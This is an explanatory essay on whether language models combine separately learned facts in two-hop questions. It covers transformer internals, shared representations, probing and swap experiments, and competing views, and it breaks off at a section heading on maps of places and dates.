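# Whether shared internal representations let language models combine separately learned facts

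## What it means for a model to combine facts it learned separately

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until those probabilities fit an enormous body of documents. In the process, the weights come to store many facts that were scattered across different documents. For example, one document might contain the sentence "Russ is married to Hay" and nothing more about Hay, while another contains "Hay was born in Showing", with no mention of Russ. A person who had read both could work out where Russ's spouse was born. Researchers still disagree about whether a language model can do so too, and what inside the network would make it possible.

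In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught existing models made-up facts that the models could not have seen before, such as that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts in sequence. Hay is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts but isn't named in the question.

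A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it may reach Yoko Ono through John Lennon, or it may answer "Yoko Ono" because her name and the song often appear together in its training text. The second route is a shortcut because it skips the bridge entity, John Lennon. A shortcut can also form with invented facts if both sentences about Hay appear in one document, since "Russ" then directly predicts "Showing". In the strict sense, combining separately learned facts therefore means that the model knows both facts, never saw them together in one training document or prompt, and still reaches Showing through Hay.

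### What a transformer does with the question

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, and that design sets the terms of the problem. The question first becomes a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then revises these vectors from bottom to top; GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 layers. No layer overwrites a vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. For position *i* at layer *ℓ* the rule is

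$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *x* is the vector at that position, *a* is what the layer's attention part adds and *m* is what its feed-forward part adds. The running sum *x* is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and everything that one layer passes to another goes through it. Once a layer has added something, it stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

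Attention moves information only from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For a given position, each head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position, reads from the vectors there, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. In the question about Russ, the vector at "spouse" is therefore the first that can reflect both the man and the marriage, so a code for Hay could form there at the earliest.

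The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and most accounts treat it as the store of facts. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives the classic picture. The layer holds a set of keys *K* and a set of values *V*, and its output is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

The incoming vector *x* matches some keys strongly and others hardly at all. The function *f* turns these matches into coefficients, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those coefficients. The paper conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the text and its value captures which tokens tend to follow. In a simplified example, one key responds to "Russ" together with "spouse", and its value pushes the vector towards "Hay". A real network spreads a fact over many keys and several layers.

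To a first approximation, facts sit in a model's feed-forward layers, but recalling one takes several steps that also involve attention. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The early feed-forward layers add many associated attributes to the vector for the subject's last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then passes to the final position, and attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute, Apple, from the subject's vector. The heads did this in about 70% of the predictions. They often held subject-attribute pairs in their own weights, so even in these models the feed-forward layers were not the only store. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*,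 Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the importance of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models, but found that in models based on Qwen, Alibaba's open family, attention in the earliest layers contributes more to recall than the feed-forward parts do.

A forward pass is one trip through all of a model's layers, and it yields one token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a model with *L* layers, information can travel at most *L* steps during a pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives figures on a related limit for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models. It calculates upper bounds on how many elementary arithmetic operations can follow one another between one readable token and the next, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Two lookups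 should fit easily within those limits. The theorems in *Ceiling of a Task* don't rule out answering a two-hop question in one pass, because they concern tasks whose number of steps grows with the length of the input, while a two-hop question always has two steps.

The order of the lookups is a more serious problem. The network must identify Hay before it can look up where Hay was born, and a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer. If the marriage is stored in the 20th layer and the birthplace in the 10th, the network identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But Balesni and colleagues point out that this explains little by itself. If facts were stored in random layers, half of all pairs would be in the right order, and more than half if the network stores some facts in several places. Bad ordering would therefore cause only some failures, so a model that fails every time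 must have another problem.

### Silent answers, written answers, and facts in the prompt

The model can avoid the ordering problem by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought. If told to work step by step, it may write "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." Once it has written "Hay", that token enters the network at the first layer like any other input, so every layer is available again for the second lookup. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe these written tokens as the only way for a standard transformer to get information from its later layers back to its earlier ones. In latent reasoning, by contrast, the network reaches "Showing" without writing any intermediate step.

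Chain of thought also changes the form in which Hay is available. Inside a forward pass, Hay exists only as a pattern of numbers that some layer has computed, but once the model writes it out, it is the same token that began the training sentence "Hay was born in Showing". A model that answers correctly only with chain of thought may therefore have stored a fact in the wrong layer, or it may represent Hay in a form that its second lookup cannot use, and the difference in scores is not enough to tell which.

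In the case so far, both facts are stored in the weights, and the model has to retrieve each one. An experimenter can instead put both facts in the prompt, just before the question, to test only whether the model can combine them. This is apparently not easy for models that have had only general training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested such models on seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that required following one of those links to a year. Guessing scores 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, the best result of any design tried, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added to the prompt. These models were modest next to the largest commercial ones and had no further training. Still,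 the result suggests that when a model fails on the Russ question, some of the difficulty can lie in combining the facts rather than retrieving them.

### Three meanings of "shared representation"

A popular explanation of how models could combine facts is that they hold the facts in a shared representation. In this literature, a representation is the pattern of numbers in the residual stream that stands for something, such as Hay. The phrase "shared representation" covers at least three different claims. Papers often don't distinguish them, but one could be true of a model without the others.

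One claim is that the code for Hay is the same whether the text says "Hay", "Russ's spouse" or the equivalent in French, or the network inferred Hay from something else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this directly in a small eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on symbolic facts. They took a two-hop query that the model answered correctly and replaced the bridge entity's vector at the fifth layer with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. If Mercer's sister is also Hay, this is like replacing the Hay of "Russ's spouse" with the Hay of "Mercer's sister" and checking whether the answer is still Showing. Early in training the swap usually changed the answer, but it usually stopped doing so at about the time the model began to answer two-hop queries it had never seen. Putting random noise in the same place spoiled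 the answer, which shows that the model was relying on that vector.

If the network represented Hay consistently across descriptions, anything it could do with Hay after one description it could also do after any other. Without that consistency, it would need a separate path to Showing from each description of Hay.

Another claim, readability across layers, is that later layers can use what an earlier layer writes. Sharing a residual stream doesn't guarantee this, because each layer reads the stream through its own weights, responding to some directions and ignoring others. *Talking Heads* describes narrow channels in which models write a feature into a small part of the stream and particular later layers read it. One such channel in GPT-2 uses three dimensions to track items in a list, and the model has trouble copying the right item when many items share those dimensions.

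The small transformers of Zhang and colleagues had consistency but still failed because they lacked readability. When a second fact had appeared in training only by itself, never as part of a two-hop query, the lower layers represented the bridge entity correctly but the upper layers could not use it. When the network learns "Hay was born in Showing", the lower layers process the token "Hay" and retrieve Showing, so the upper layers learn only to turn a code for Showing into the word. In support of this explanation, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear map predicted what the upper layers did almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop queries. Balesni and colleagues had offered a similar guess for full-sized models, that a code for Hay that is good at making the network print "Hay" may work poorly for looking up Hay's birthplace. For the Russ question, then,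 readability would link the two lookups, and consistency alone would not be enough.

The most ambitious claim is that models use broadcast, in which a process writes a small, privileged code once and many other processes can read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, borrows the idea from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes share a common workspace. The study identifies its candidate code with the J-lens, a method for finding the internal directions that dispose a model to say particular words. This code accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's internal vectors. A model could answer the Russ question without broadcast. A dedicated channel from one layer to another that carried only spouses, and served only questions about birthplaces, would be enough to get from Russ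 to Showing, but it wouldn't help with Hay's job, age or the first letter of Hay's name. If all of these lookups could read the code for Hay, the network could answer questions for which nobody had trained a dedicated channel.

From here on, a "common format" means a code that stays the same regardless of what produced it or what will use it. This is a demanding standard, and evidence that English and French sentences about Hay produce similar vectors supports consistency but not the other two claims.

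### Presence, sufficiency and necessity

A probe is a simple linear map that researchers train to read some property off a model's internal vectors. If a probe can recover "Hay" while the network is processing "Russ's spouse", the information is present at that point, but the network may not use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a clear example. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on Spanish passages and, using the J-lens, could read the word "Spanish" inside the model about equally often in all four. When they replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named the language as French and, asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still spot a French sentence slipped into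 the text, so those two tasks did not depend on the information in that form. A probe's failure to find "Hay" is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a way that a linear map cannot read.

That overwriting is a swap: it replaces one concept's internal code with another's and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Given a direction for each of the two concepts, side by side in a matrix *V*, the experimenter reads off how much of each the vector *h* contains, *c* = *V*⁺*h* (*V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*), exchanges the two amounts, and writes them back:

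$$h_{\text{new}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where *σ* does the exchanging. In the same study, Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and with 6 after a swap of "spider" for "ant". The new answer matters more than the loss of the old one, since any sort of damage could have made the model wrong, while only a working second lookup would make it right about ants. A successful swap thus shows sufficiency, in that changing this code is enough to change the answer. One has to check that the code for the spider doesn't already contain a trace of "8", and the researchers did so by showing that swapping the animal takes effect at an earlier layer than swapping the number. What a swap cannot show is that the model has no other route. Nor does it bear on whether the facts were learned separately: spiders, webs and eight legs must have appeared together in a great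 many training documents, which Russ and Showing never did.

An ablation removes something from a model to see what fails. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens across a few neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a broader ablation, which removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a band of layers. The heaviest version brought accuracy on two-hop questions close to zero but barely affected sentiment classification, and performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps. If removing a component breaks an answer but not the tasks that shouldn't need that component, the component is necessary for that answer in that model.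 A result where nothing fails is harder to interpret, because the network may have a second route to the answer, or the experimenter may have removed less than intended. Choe and colleagues had the second problem when they removed early attention from Qwen-based models by one standard method and saw almost no difference. They detected its role in recalling facts only when they blocked its output completely.

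## Three views of what makes combination possible

Researchers who use these tools expect to find different things. Some think a model can combine separately learned facts because it keeps them in a common format (the common-format view). Others think the model has both facts but can't connect them because it encodes Hay one way as an answer and another way as a starting point (the mismatch view). Sceptics doubt that models do much combining and attribute most right answers to remembered associations (the shortcut view). These labels are for convenience, and many researchers would accept parts of more than one view.

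### A common format makes combination possible

The simplest argument for a common format is that it requires fewer parts. Suppose a model has 30 ways of identifying a country and can answer 20 kinds of question about it. It might read the country's name in English or Japanese, or infer the country from a capital, a currency, a river or a novelist's nationality. The questions might ask for the country's main language, continent or head of government. A network with a dedicated pathway for each pairing would need 30 × 20 = 600 pathways. A network with one code for each country would need only 50 parts, 30 that each turn one kind of clue into the code and 20 that each turn the code into one kind of answer.

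With *m* ways of arriving at an intermediate answer and *n* things to ask about it, a model needs *m* × *n* dedicated pathways, or *m* + *n* writers and readers if they share a representation. Both totals are four when *m* and *n* are two, but the gap widens quickly as they grow. If *m* and *n* were 20 and 30, and there were also ten things to ask about each resulting answer, three-step questions would take 6,000 dedicated pathways, or 60 writers and readers.

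A common code reduces both the number of parts and the amount of training a network needs, and the reduction in training may matter more. A network can learn a dedicated pathway only from examples of that pairing, so it would need examples of all 600 kinds of question. With a common code, 30 well-chosen questions could use every writer and every reader at least once, and the network could then answer the other 570 kinds without having seen them in training. If it later learned which side of the road people drive on in each country, one new reader would work with all 30 ways of arriving at the country.

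According to this argument, training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to write a code for Hay, and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to read one. If the two codes are the same, the network can connect Russ to Showing even if no document mentions them together.

The idea is much older than language models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn observed that people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts have recurring parts, so the same mental symbol for John appears in both thoughts and only its role changes. They meant this as an objection to neural networks. One can wire up a network that handles the first thought but not the second, so they argued that the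 design of such networks gives no reason to expect systematicity.

Gareth Evans had proposed a related requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is *F*, and has a conception of what it is to be *G*, they must also be able to think that *a* is *G*. Philosophers call this the generality constraint. For example, anyone who can think that Russ is married to Hay, and who understands what it is to be born in Showing, must be able to entertain the thought that Hay was born there. Evans meant this as a condition for having such thoughts at all, and he left open what kind of mechanism might satisfy it.

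A system may be able to entertain a thought without being able to infer it. Stephen Stich came closer to the two-hop problem in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), which distinguished beliefs from other information-bearing states by what they can combine with. A belief can combine with almost any other belief to yield a conclusion, while the states that help us parse a sentence are inferentially isolated. Stich imagined someone who believes that a certain linguistic theory is wrong if a certain rule governs the language. This person may use the rule every time they understand a sentence, but this does not lead them to conclude that the theory is wrong. In Stich's terms, the common-format view is a proposal about what ends a fact's inferential isolation.

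Cognitive science supplied a mechanism for combining information, the shared workspace. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) credit the initial idea to the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors working quickly, in parallel and largely in isolation. The workspace selects one piece of information at a time and broadcasts it to all the processors, so that they can work together on tasks none of them could do alone. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the neural version of this theory, add that human conscious processing rests on something like a symbolic language of thought, implemented in a continuous biological system. That brings the workspace theory close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, which relies on recurring symbols.

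*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, extends the argument to transformers. They reason that a common format lets intermediate results be "written once and read by many neural processes". They expect a model to benefit whenever it has to chain steps, apply a general operation in an unfamiliar context or answer questions about its own processing. The brain's workspace relies on signals that loop back, which a forward pass lacks. But a network without loops can reproduce as many steps of a looping network as it has layers, so they don't think this difference defeats the argument.

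They also propose an explanation for why the format would consist of words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so every internal result must eventually become a word, and a code already aligned with the vocabulary needs little translation. Another possible reason is that a model's inputs and outputs are the same kind of thing. A brain has to convert sights and sounds into commands to muscles, whereas a language model reads and writes tokens. If the first explanation is right, models that can also generate images might develop a visual part of the workspace.

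Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, turns the counting argument into a test. If Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, replacing France with China in one copy would change at most one answer. If the same replacement changes the answers about the capital, the language and the continent together, as in Anthropic's example, the inference is that the questions share a representation. That inference could be wrong, because the network might write several copies whenever it meets France, and a direction found by averaging over many contexts might include all of them, so that one swap would replace them all. Even then, the copies would function much like a shared representation, because each part of the network that writes the country would supply every part that reads it.

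The counting argument favours a shared code for countries, and perhaps another for people and another for numbers, but it gives no reason to put all of these in one workspace. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long make this point in the same collection of commentaries. They distinguish a set of representations that are each widely accessible from a unified stream of them, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and what it affects. Some representations might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little contact between the two. They offer this only as an illustration, but a shared code would be just as efficient for 30 writers and 20 readers in a model organised that way.

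A list of active concepts also cannot show who did what to whom, since "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the J-lens has this limitation: a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model binds them together. Butlin and his co-authors suggest that a better description of the workspace might include separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. That would help with binding, but if Hay-as-spouse and Hay-as-person-born-somewhere had different codes, the network would again need something to connect them.

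### The facts are there, but their formats do not fit

On the mismatch view, the difficulty is that training teaches the network to use the shared entity differently in each fact. It learns to produce Hay as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to use Hay as an input when it learns that Hay was born in Showing. To name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing out the intermediate step, it needs Hay in both roles within a single forward pass. Balesni and colleagues speculate that models often fail at this, yet succeed when they write out the step, because a representation trained to make the network print "Hay" may be unsuitable for looking up facts about Hay.

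The design of a transformer makes the conjecture plausible. To score each word as a possible next token, the network normalises its final vector *h* and compares it with a direction *u* for that word:

$$\mathrm{score}(\text{Hay}) = u_{\text{Hay}} \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h)$$

Training on the marriage sentence therefore pushes the network to produce vectors that point along *u*, the output vector for Hay. In the birthplace sentence, "Hay" is an input token, so the network looks up a different vector, *e*, in its input table. The keys that retrieve Showing learn to respond to whatever the early layers compute from *e*. Neither sentence trains those keys to respond to *u*.

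A simplified calculation shows how bad the mismatch could be. If a key points exactly along the input code, and the output code is an unrelated direction in a space of *d* dimensions, the typical cosine between them (a measure of how closely they point the same way) is 1/√*d*. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so the key would respond to the output code less than 2% as strongly as to the input code. The mismatch in real networks is generally smaller, because several layers transform both codes and training may bring them closer together. But the example shows how a model could store both facts correctly and even compute "Hay" as the intermediate step, yet retrieve nothing from the second lookup.

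The conjecture would also explain why facts are easier to combine when they appear together in a document or prompt. If one training document contains both, the model can learn the shortcut from Russ to Showing. If both are in the prompt, attention can read them from the text, so the model doesn't have to recall either from its weights. The conjecture also fits the reversal curse, in which models that learn a fact in one direction often can't give it in the other. For example, training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" may not help a model answer "Whose spouse is Hay?" This suggests that training can store a fact as a one-way route from an input to an output, as the mismatch view requires.

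On this view, written text is what lets a model combine facts. When the model writes "Hay", it turns the output code into a token, and on the next pass the input table turns that token into the input code. Writing thus translates between the two formats, and any model that generates text can already do this. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the vector behind that choice has thousands of entries, but 17 bits is enough for a bridge entity with a short name.

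Supporters of a common format think writing out tokens helps by lengthening the computation, rather than by repairing a broken connection as the mismatch view holds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* treats writing and rereading tokens as one way a model computes with its workspace. In a single pass, the workspace can carry a computation through only as many steps as the model has layers. Written tokens let the computation continue indefinitely, though each token can carry only limited information forward.

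#### The order of the layers

Even if the formats matched, the marriage would still have to sit in an earlier layer than the birthplace. Balesni and colleagues estimate that chance would arrange this about half the time, and a short calculation shows where the figure comes from. Suppose that each fact occupies one layer, chosen at random from *L*. The probability that the first fact comes earlier is

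$$P(\ell_1 < \ell_2) = \frac{L-1}{2L}$$

Their layer experiments use Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. This gives 31/64, or 48%, which is below one half because some pairs land in the same layer.

Extra copies of a fact improve the odds. With *m* copies of the first fact and *n* of the second, the chain fails only if every copy of the second comes before every copy of the first. Leaving ties aside, the probability of success is then

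$$P = 1 - \frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n)!}$$

Two copies of each fact raise it from one half to five sixths.

The estimate of one half falls under other assumptions. If each fact needed a block of four neighbouring layers out of the 32, and the second block had to start after the first ended, the chance of a workable order would be 39%. If every fact's block also had to fit within the same eight layers, only one of the 25 possible arrangements would work, or 4%. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that transformers store a fact mostly in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. If those layers were much the same for every fact, the 4% case would be the realistic one. The estimate of one half therefore rules out layer order as a full explanation only if facts are spread fairly evenly across the layers.

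A direct test is possible without that assumption. Balesni and colleagues used training to force the facts into the right order, and the model still failed to combine them. This result is consistent with the mismatch conjecture but doesn't confirm it.

Layer order is also a problem for the counting argument. Thirty writers and 20 readers cover all 600 pairings only if every writer is in an earlier layer than every reader. If they were scattered across layers at random, the reader would come before the writer in roughly half the pairings, and the network would need extra copies to cover those. A common format therefore also requires concepts to form early enough for readers in later layers to use them.

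#### Where the conjecture is weakest

The conjecture applies to any two facts that a model learned separately, so it does not predict which ones the model will combine. Balesni and colleagues found that models sometimes combine a newly taught first fact with a second one already known from general training, but they concede that they can't explain why this works in some cases and not others. A familiar item, such as a programming language, may have appeared so often as both an answer and a starting point that the network has learned to use one code for both, whereas Hay has not appeared often in both roles. If so, the mismatch can disappear as a new item becomes familiar, which is a considerably weaker claim than that transformers have trouble connecting facts in general.

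The conflict with the common-format view is sharpest over words. The J-lens is designed to find directions that dispose a model to say a word now or later. The Anthropic researchers propose that the model reasons with these directions, which are output codes in a broad sense. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a code shaped for output works poorly as input. If components throughout the network have learned to read output-like codes, that suspicion is wrong for those components. Because the J-lens averages over later positions, it may also pick out something more general than the code for printing a word immediately. The two groups would then be describing different codes for Hay.

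### Most apparent combination is memory

The arguments for the shortcut view come largely from researchers who would not fully accept it. Balesni and colleagues believe that models can combine facts silently, but warn that shortcuts can account for success on questions about real people and places. This is hard to check because a large model's training text is too big to search reliably for every sentence that might have given an answer away. They report that, in earlier work, memorised answers accounted for most, but not all, of the silent success on such questions.

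Memorising answers may seem wasteful, and the counting argument can be extended to estimate how much extra storage it needs. Suppose there are 10,000 people, each with a country of birth, and 200 countries with 20 facts about each. Storing these separately takes 10,000 + 4,000 = 14,000 entries. Storing the answer to every question that combines them, such as "What is the capital of the country where this person was born?", takes 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 entries, about 14 times as many.

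A sceptic can accept that arithmetic and still deny that it settles the question. Networks with billions of weights have spare capacity, and people don't ask all 200,000 questions equally often. They mostly ask about a few famous people and a few obvious properties, and the training text states those answers directly. Similarly, needing fewer parts than 600 separate pathways is an advantage for a common code only if training rewards success across most of the 600. If a tenth of the pairings made up nearly all the questions in the text, 60 memorised pathways would serve almost as well as 50 writers and readers.

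Local rules can fill many of the remaining gaps. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where the wife of a man called Haruki was born. "Tokyo" is a good guess from the name Haruki alone, since most people marry someone from their own country. The model needs no internal representation of the wife, and would be wrong only for couples who are exceptions to the rule. Many such rules together could produce a respectable score on a test of two-hop questions about real people, but the score should fall sharply on questions about the exceptions.

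Performance on longer problems gives a related reason for doubt. Balesni and colleagues cite work by Nouha Dziri and others, who found that transformers did increasingly badly on compositional tasks, such as multiplying long numbers, as the problems became more complex. One would hope for a gentler decline from a model that had learned a general way to chain operations. The argument is weaker for two-hop questions, because a steep decline over many steps could also come from errors that add up or from a shortage of layers, and neither need stop a model from connecting two facts.

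Sceptics also argue that a distinct cluster of vectors labelled "France" may reflect how neatly the world, and the researcher's list, divides into countries more than how the network works. Texts about France resemble one another in any language, so a network trained to predict text will tend to give them similar vectors. A probe for countries will find this pattern whether or not the network uses it to answer questions.

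*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how much the apparent mechanism depends on the method used to read a model's internal vectors. It applies two linear methods to the same vectors, recorded while Claude worked on a question whose bridge entity was Mars and whose answer was "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers, which looks like a chain of reasoning. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, gave "red" from 38% of the way up, which looks like direct association. The paper favors the J-lens with good reason, since removing the directions it finds disturbs answers to multi-step questions about twice as much as removing those found by the tuned lens. But the readouts alone would support either interpretation.

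Even the success of interventions may partly reflect how researchers chose the directions. Butlin and his co-authors note that the J-lens selects directions for their effects on later output, so it would tend to find influential ones even if each worked by a different mechanism. They don't think this makes the results trivial, because the method doesn't guarantee that directions linked to speech will also carry intermediate steps. But they argue that wide influence alone doesn't show that the influential codes belong to one system, and I think that point is hard to dismiss.

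The weakness of the shortcut view is the word "mostly". One well-controlled success would refute the strong form of the view, that models never combine separately learned facts silently, and Balesni and colleagues believe they have found one. The moderate form is a claim about proportions, which no single experiment can settle. It is worth testing only if it makes a specific prediction, for example that scores fall close to chance once an experimenter has closed off every shortcut, however large the model.

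### What each view predicts

All three views predict that writing out the steps will help. On the common-format view, writing lengthens the computation. On the mismatch view, it translates between codes. On the shortcut view, it splits an unfamiliar question into two familiar ones that the model can answer from memory. A higher score with written steps than without them is therefore not evidence for one view over the others. Their predictions differ on the following points.

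| Dispute | Common-format view | Mismatch view | Shortcut view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models encode facts in a common format? | Yes. The code for an item stays the same across wordings and languages, and later layers can read it. | Only in part. Different descriptions may yield one code, but an item has different codes as an answer and as a starting point. | Probes will find similar vectors, but similarity is no sign of use. |
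| Do models combine facts they never saw together? | Yes, if both facts use the format, even for pairings absent from training. | Seldom in silence, reliably in writing. | Close to chance once no shortcut is available. |
| What happens inside during a two-hop question? | The bridge entity appears before the answer, and swapping it changes the answer to match. | The bridge entity often appears but the next lookup gets nothing from it. Supplying it in the right code rescues the answer. | The answer often forms without the bridge entity, or survives its removal. |
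| What kind of training helps? | Varied use of an item, after which each new reader works with all existing writers. | Practice with the same item as both an answer and a starting point. | Frequent appearance of the first item together with the answer. |
| Can one code serve many inferences? | Yes. One swap redirects many kinds of question. | Only for lookups that have learned to read that code. | Rarely. Swaps work on familiar questions and fail on unusual ones. |
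| Does flexible inference fail without the shared code? | Yes, on the strong version, while routine tasks survive. | Silent inference fails where it relied on a matching code, and written steps can replace it. | Most two-hop answers survive, apart from general damage. |

The common-format and mismatch views are more compatible than their names suggest. A model might represent France in a common format after training on millions of documents that mention it, but have no such format for Hay, who appeared only in one small set of training examples. The mismatch view even partly supports the common-format view, since it explains failure by the lack of a code that both lookups can use. It does rule out the idea that every fact enters the common format as soon as the model learns it.

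The mismatch and shortcut views can also both be true. If incompatible codes usually block silent combination, most of the remaining right answers must come from another source, probably memory. But the mismatch view implies that making the codes match would improve two-hop answers, even if the first item and the answer have never appeared together. The shortcut view gives no reason to expect this.

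A model can use both a common format and shortcuts, even on the same question. Balesni and colleagues mention a study by Jack Lindsey and others that found both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one route to the answer through the bridge entity and another that was direct. The two views conflict only when each is meant to explain most correct two-hop answers. If shortcuts explain nearly all of these answers, a common format can't be the usual mechanism, even if it works well in selected examples.

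Another view is that a common format is sufficient for flexible inference but not necessary. The counting argument shows that a shared code is efficient, but a large enough network could instead use 600 separate pathways, or a dozen small hubs that each serve one kind of item. Successful swaps would be consistent with these alternatives, and only ablations could rule them out.

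## Whether models encode facts in a common format

A model holds facts in a common format only if its representation of an item stays the same regardless of what produced it, and later layers can read that representation. Researchers have mostly looked for such representations where the right answer is easy to check, such as the positions of cities on a map or discs on a game board. They mainly use linear probes, and how informative a probe's score is depends on how they fit the probe and what they compare it with.

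### Reading a latitude off a vector

To build a probe for latitude, a researcher runs thousands of place names through a model and saves the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name. These vectors become the rows of a table *A*, and the true latitudes become a column *Y*. The probe is a list of weights *W*, one for each entry of the vector, that brings *AW* as close as possible to *Y*. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted theirs by ridge regression, which also penalises large weights:

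$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}Y$$

The number *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *I* is the identity matrix.

Suppose that vectors have only two entries. The vector for Cairo (latitude 30) is (1, 1), for Paris (49) it is (2, 0.9) and for Nairobi (−1) it is (0, −0.1). With *λ* = 0, the formula gives weights of 20 and 10, which fit all three cities exactly. For Paris, 20 × 2 + 10 × 0.9 = 49. If the vector for Madrid, which was not used in the fitting, is (1.5, 1.2), the probe predicts a latitude of 20 × 1.5 + 10 × 1.2 = 42, about two degrees too far north. Raising *λ* to 0.1 changes the weights to roughly 19.5 and 10.3. The prediction for Paris is then slightly too low, at 48.2, but the prediction for Madrid improves to 41.5.

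Madrid is the city that counts. In the largest Llama-2 model, Meta's open model of 2023, each vector has 8,192 entries, so a probe without a penalty could fit 8,000 places to almost any latitudes, including invented ones. Researchers therefore set some places aside and score the probe only on those. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where *y* is the true latitude, *ŷ* the probe's reading and *ȳ* the average latitude. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

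Held-out testing doesn't rule out that a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the experimenter gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well does so through its own capacity. Probing an untrained network is a similar check. Random labels don't help much with place names, though, because each name occurs only once and no probe could predict a random latitude for a new place. The greater risk with place names is that the name itself reveals the location.

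Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this danger by predicting the same property from the text alone, without the model. The result is a floor, and the best score that the full input would allow is a ceiling. What matters is how much of the gap the probe closes:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In one case, the floor explains nearly all of the reported accuracy. Earlier researchers had read users' age, gender, education and economic status from a Llama-2 chat model with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only short sequences from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. A lower ceiling can also explain a lower score. When Garg tested small transformers on data that revealed less about a hidden quantity, the probe's score for a related statistic fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share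 of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe closed rose from 78% to 82%. The raw score therefore fell because of the data, and the model's representation was about as good as before.

### Maps of places and dates

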